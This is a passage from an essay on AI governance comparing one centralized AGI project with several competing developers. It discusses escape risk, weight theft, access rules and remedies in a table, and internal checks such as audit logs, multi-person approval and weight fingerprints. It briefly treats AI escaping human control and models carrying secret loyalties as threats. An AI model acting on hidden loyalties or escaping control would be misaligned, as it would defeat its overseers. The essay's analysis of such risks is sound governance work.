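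The most serious objection to this conclusion is that each additional project is another chance to build an AI that escapes human control. If each project had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, there would be a 23 per cent chance that at least one of five projects would. Having fewer projects would then be safer even if they weren't racing each other, provided that one dangerous AI could do more damage than the safe ones could prevent.

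The 23 per cent figure is too high if projects make the same mistakes or learn from one another. One careful project could make the others safer by publishing a reliable safety method or showing convincingly that the usual methods fail. Even so, Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion depends partly on their view that misaligned AI has less than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. Someone who thought the chance was 50 per cent might accept much more concentrated power in exchange for a modest reduction in that risk.

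The risk of theft is another reason to prefer one project. If spies had a 40 per cent chance of stealing the weights from a combined project, and an independent 20 per cent chance of stealing them from each of four separate projects, they would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding against at least one of the four. The government would have to protect all four very well to remove that disadvantage. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, also concedes that separate developers may find it harder to agree on safety standards.

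Some proposals try to make a single project less powerful. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) identifies seven safety features for a project under the US government's direct control. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a project that only pre-trains models and tests their safety. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. This would divide power over customers among many sellers, but the project would still have the first and best access to its models, and that access is the main concern about a coup.

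### Amodei's unease and the danger of wide access

Some of the people who gain most from this concentration say it worries them. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Amodei told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the power AI companies had gained "almost overnight, almost by accident." His January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, had ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. He admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of an AI company, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

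Amodei says such warnings are not in Anthropic's commercial interest. They could put off some customers, but they could also lead officials deciding whom to regulate to trust Anthropic more than its rivals. He and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, but this would not change who controls Anthropic's models. Sam Altman has also rejected the idea of one dominant company.

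Amodei does not conclude that everyone should have the most powerful models. In the same essay, he warns of "a serious risk of a major attack" across millions of people and a few years, one that might kill millions. Even if only one in 10 million users attempted an attack each year and only 1 per cent of attempts succeeded, a billion users would carry out an average of one successful attack a year.

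The number of developers does not determine how many people can use the best AI, since one developer could sell its best model to the whole world and eight could all keep theirs secret. Forethought recommends deciding who gets access based on what the AI can do. Under its proposal, several government bodies would oversee AI that can design weapons, and the people who protect critical computer systems would get hacking tools before anyone else. The public would usually get AI that is good at political strategy, because anyone with exclusive access to it might gain an overwhelming advantage.

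### Remedies with two, four and eight developers

Gahntz recommends interoperability, cheaper switching between cloud providers, public purchasing from a range of suppliers, and conditions on public AI spending, because these measures would help in most of his four markets. The best remedy also depends on how many developers remain. The entries below are judgements based on the arguments above, not measured effects.

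| Remedy | Two developers | Four developers | Eight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural separation: cloud companies may not own developers | Helps independent rivals, but leaves a duopoly | Most useful, if developers can survive without their owners | Could force weaker developers to close |
| Access and interoperability rules | Need limits on prices as well | Easier switching may be enough | Help mainly with cloud services |
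| Public compute: state-funded chips for outside users | Could support a third developer, at great cost | Better used for auditing and research | Better used for auditing and research |
| Open weights | Large fall in prices, with a risk of misuse | Smaller fall in prices, same risk | Very small fall in prices, same risk |
| Shared ownership | Gives more people a say, but could end competition | Could undo the benefit of having four | Could undo the benefit of having eight |
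| Internal checks | Vital, because only one rival can inspect each developer | Easier for outsiders to compare | Hard to enforce everywhere |

Structural separation could reduce the number of developers it was meant to protect, because several belong to larger companies and might lose their funding if those companies had to sell them. Separating model training from model sales would avoid that problem, but it would do little about a duopoly, because even with many competing sellers, all of them would have to pay whatever the two developers charged.

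An access rule could also limit a leader's advantage. Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring the leading project to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more operations. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.6-fold a year, and Forethought cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year. Together, these increase effective compute about 14-fold a year, so a tenfold gap equals ten to eleven months of progress.

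If AI research sped up ninefold, as in Davidson's estimate of three years' progress in four months, the same gap would shrink to about five weeks. A rule that let the leader keep each model to itself for a year would do nothing to limit such a lead. But a sharing rule creates more copies of the weights that could be stolen. With two developers, the leader would give its weights to one rival, and with eight it might have to give them to seven, including any with poor security.

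Public compute would have to be enormous to create a new frontier developer. One of the largest training runs in 2030 is projected to cost $18 billion to $38 billion, more than most governments spend on science in a year. A much smaller public cloud could let independent auditors look for secret loyalties in AI models. But if a president controlled that cloud, it might strengthen the government more than its critics.

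Open weights benefit customers most when few developers compete, while the danger of misuse is about the same however many developers there are. Open weights also distribute power less evenly than they appear to, because a company with a million chips could run vastly more copies of the same downloaded model than a citizen with one computer.

Shared ownership could give workers, the public or several countries a vote on a developer's decisions. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a case in which the first developer of AGI effectively becomes a world government, and argues that such a project should be government-led, multilateral and temporary. Shared ownership can also weaken competition in an ordinary market. If one fund controlled all four developers and told them to maximise their joint profit, they would charge the same price as a monopolist.

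Internal checks limit what a developer's leaders can do with their own AI. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." An essay in Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits the power of the ruler, and that Anthropic's document does not set out to do this. Anthropic writes the rules and trains the model, so it could change both.

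Forethought proposes checks that would be harder for one executive to remove. Developers would log how staff use internal models, require several people to approve risky work, and store a digital fingerprint of each model's weights so that others could detect tampering. Outside auditors would examine the training data and code as well as the finished model.

The more developers there are, the harder it is to get all of them to accept such checks, as with safety agreements. A lapse would usually be most dangerous at the developer with the most capable internal models, so auditors with too few staff to cover every developer should start there.
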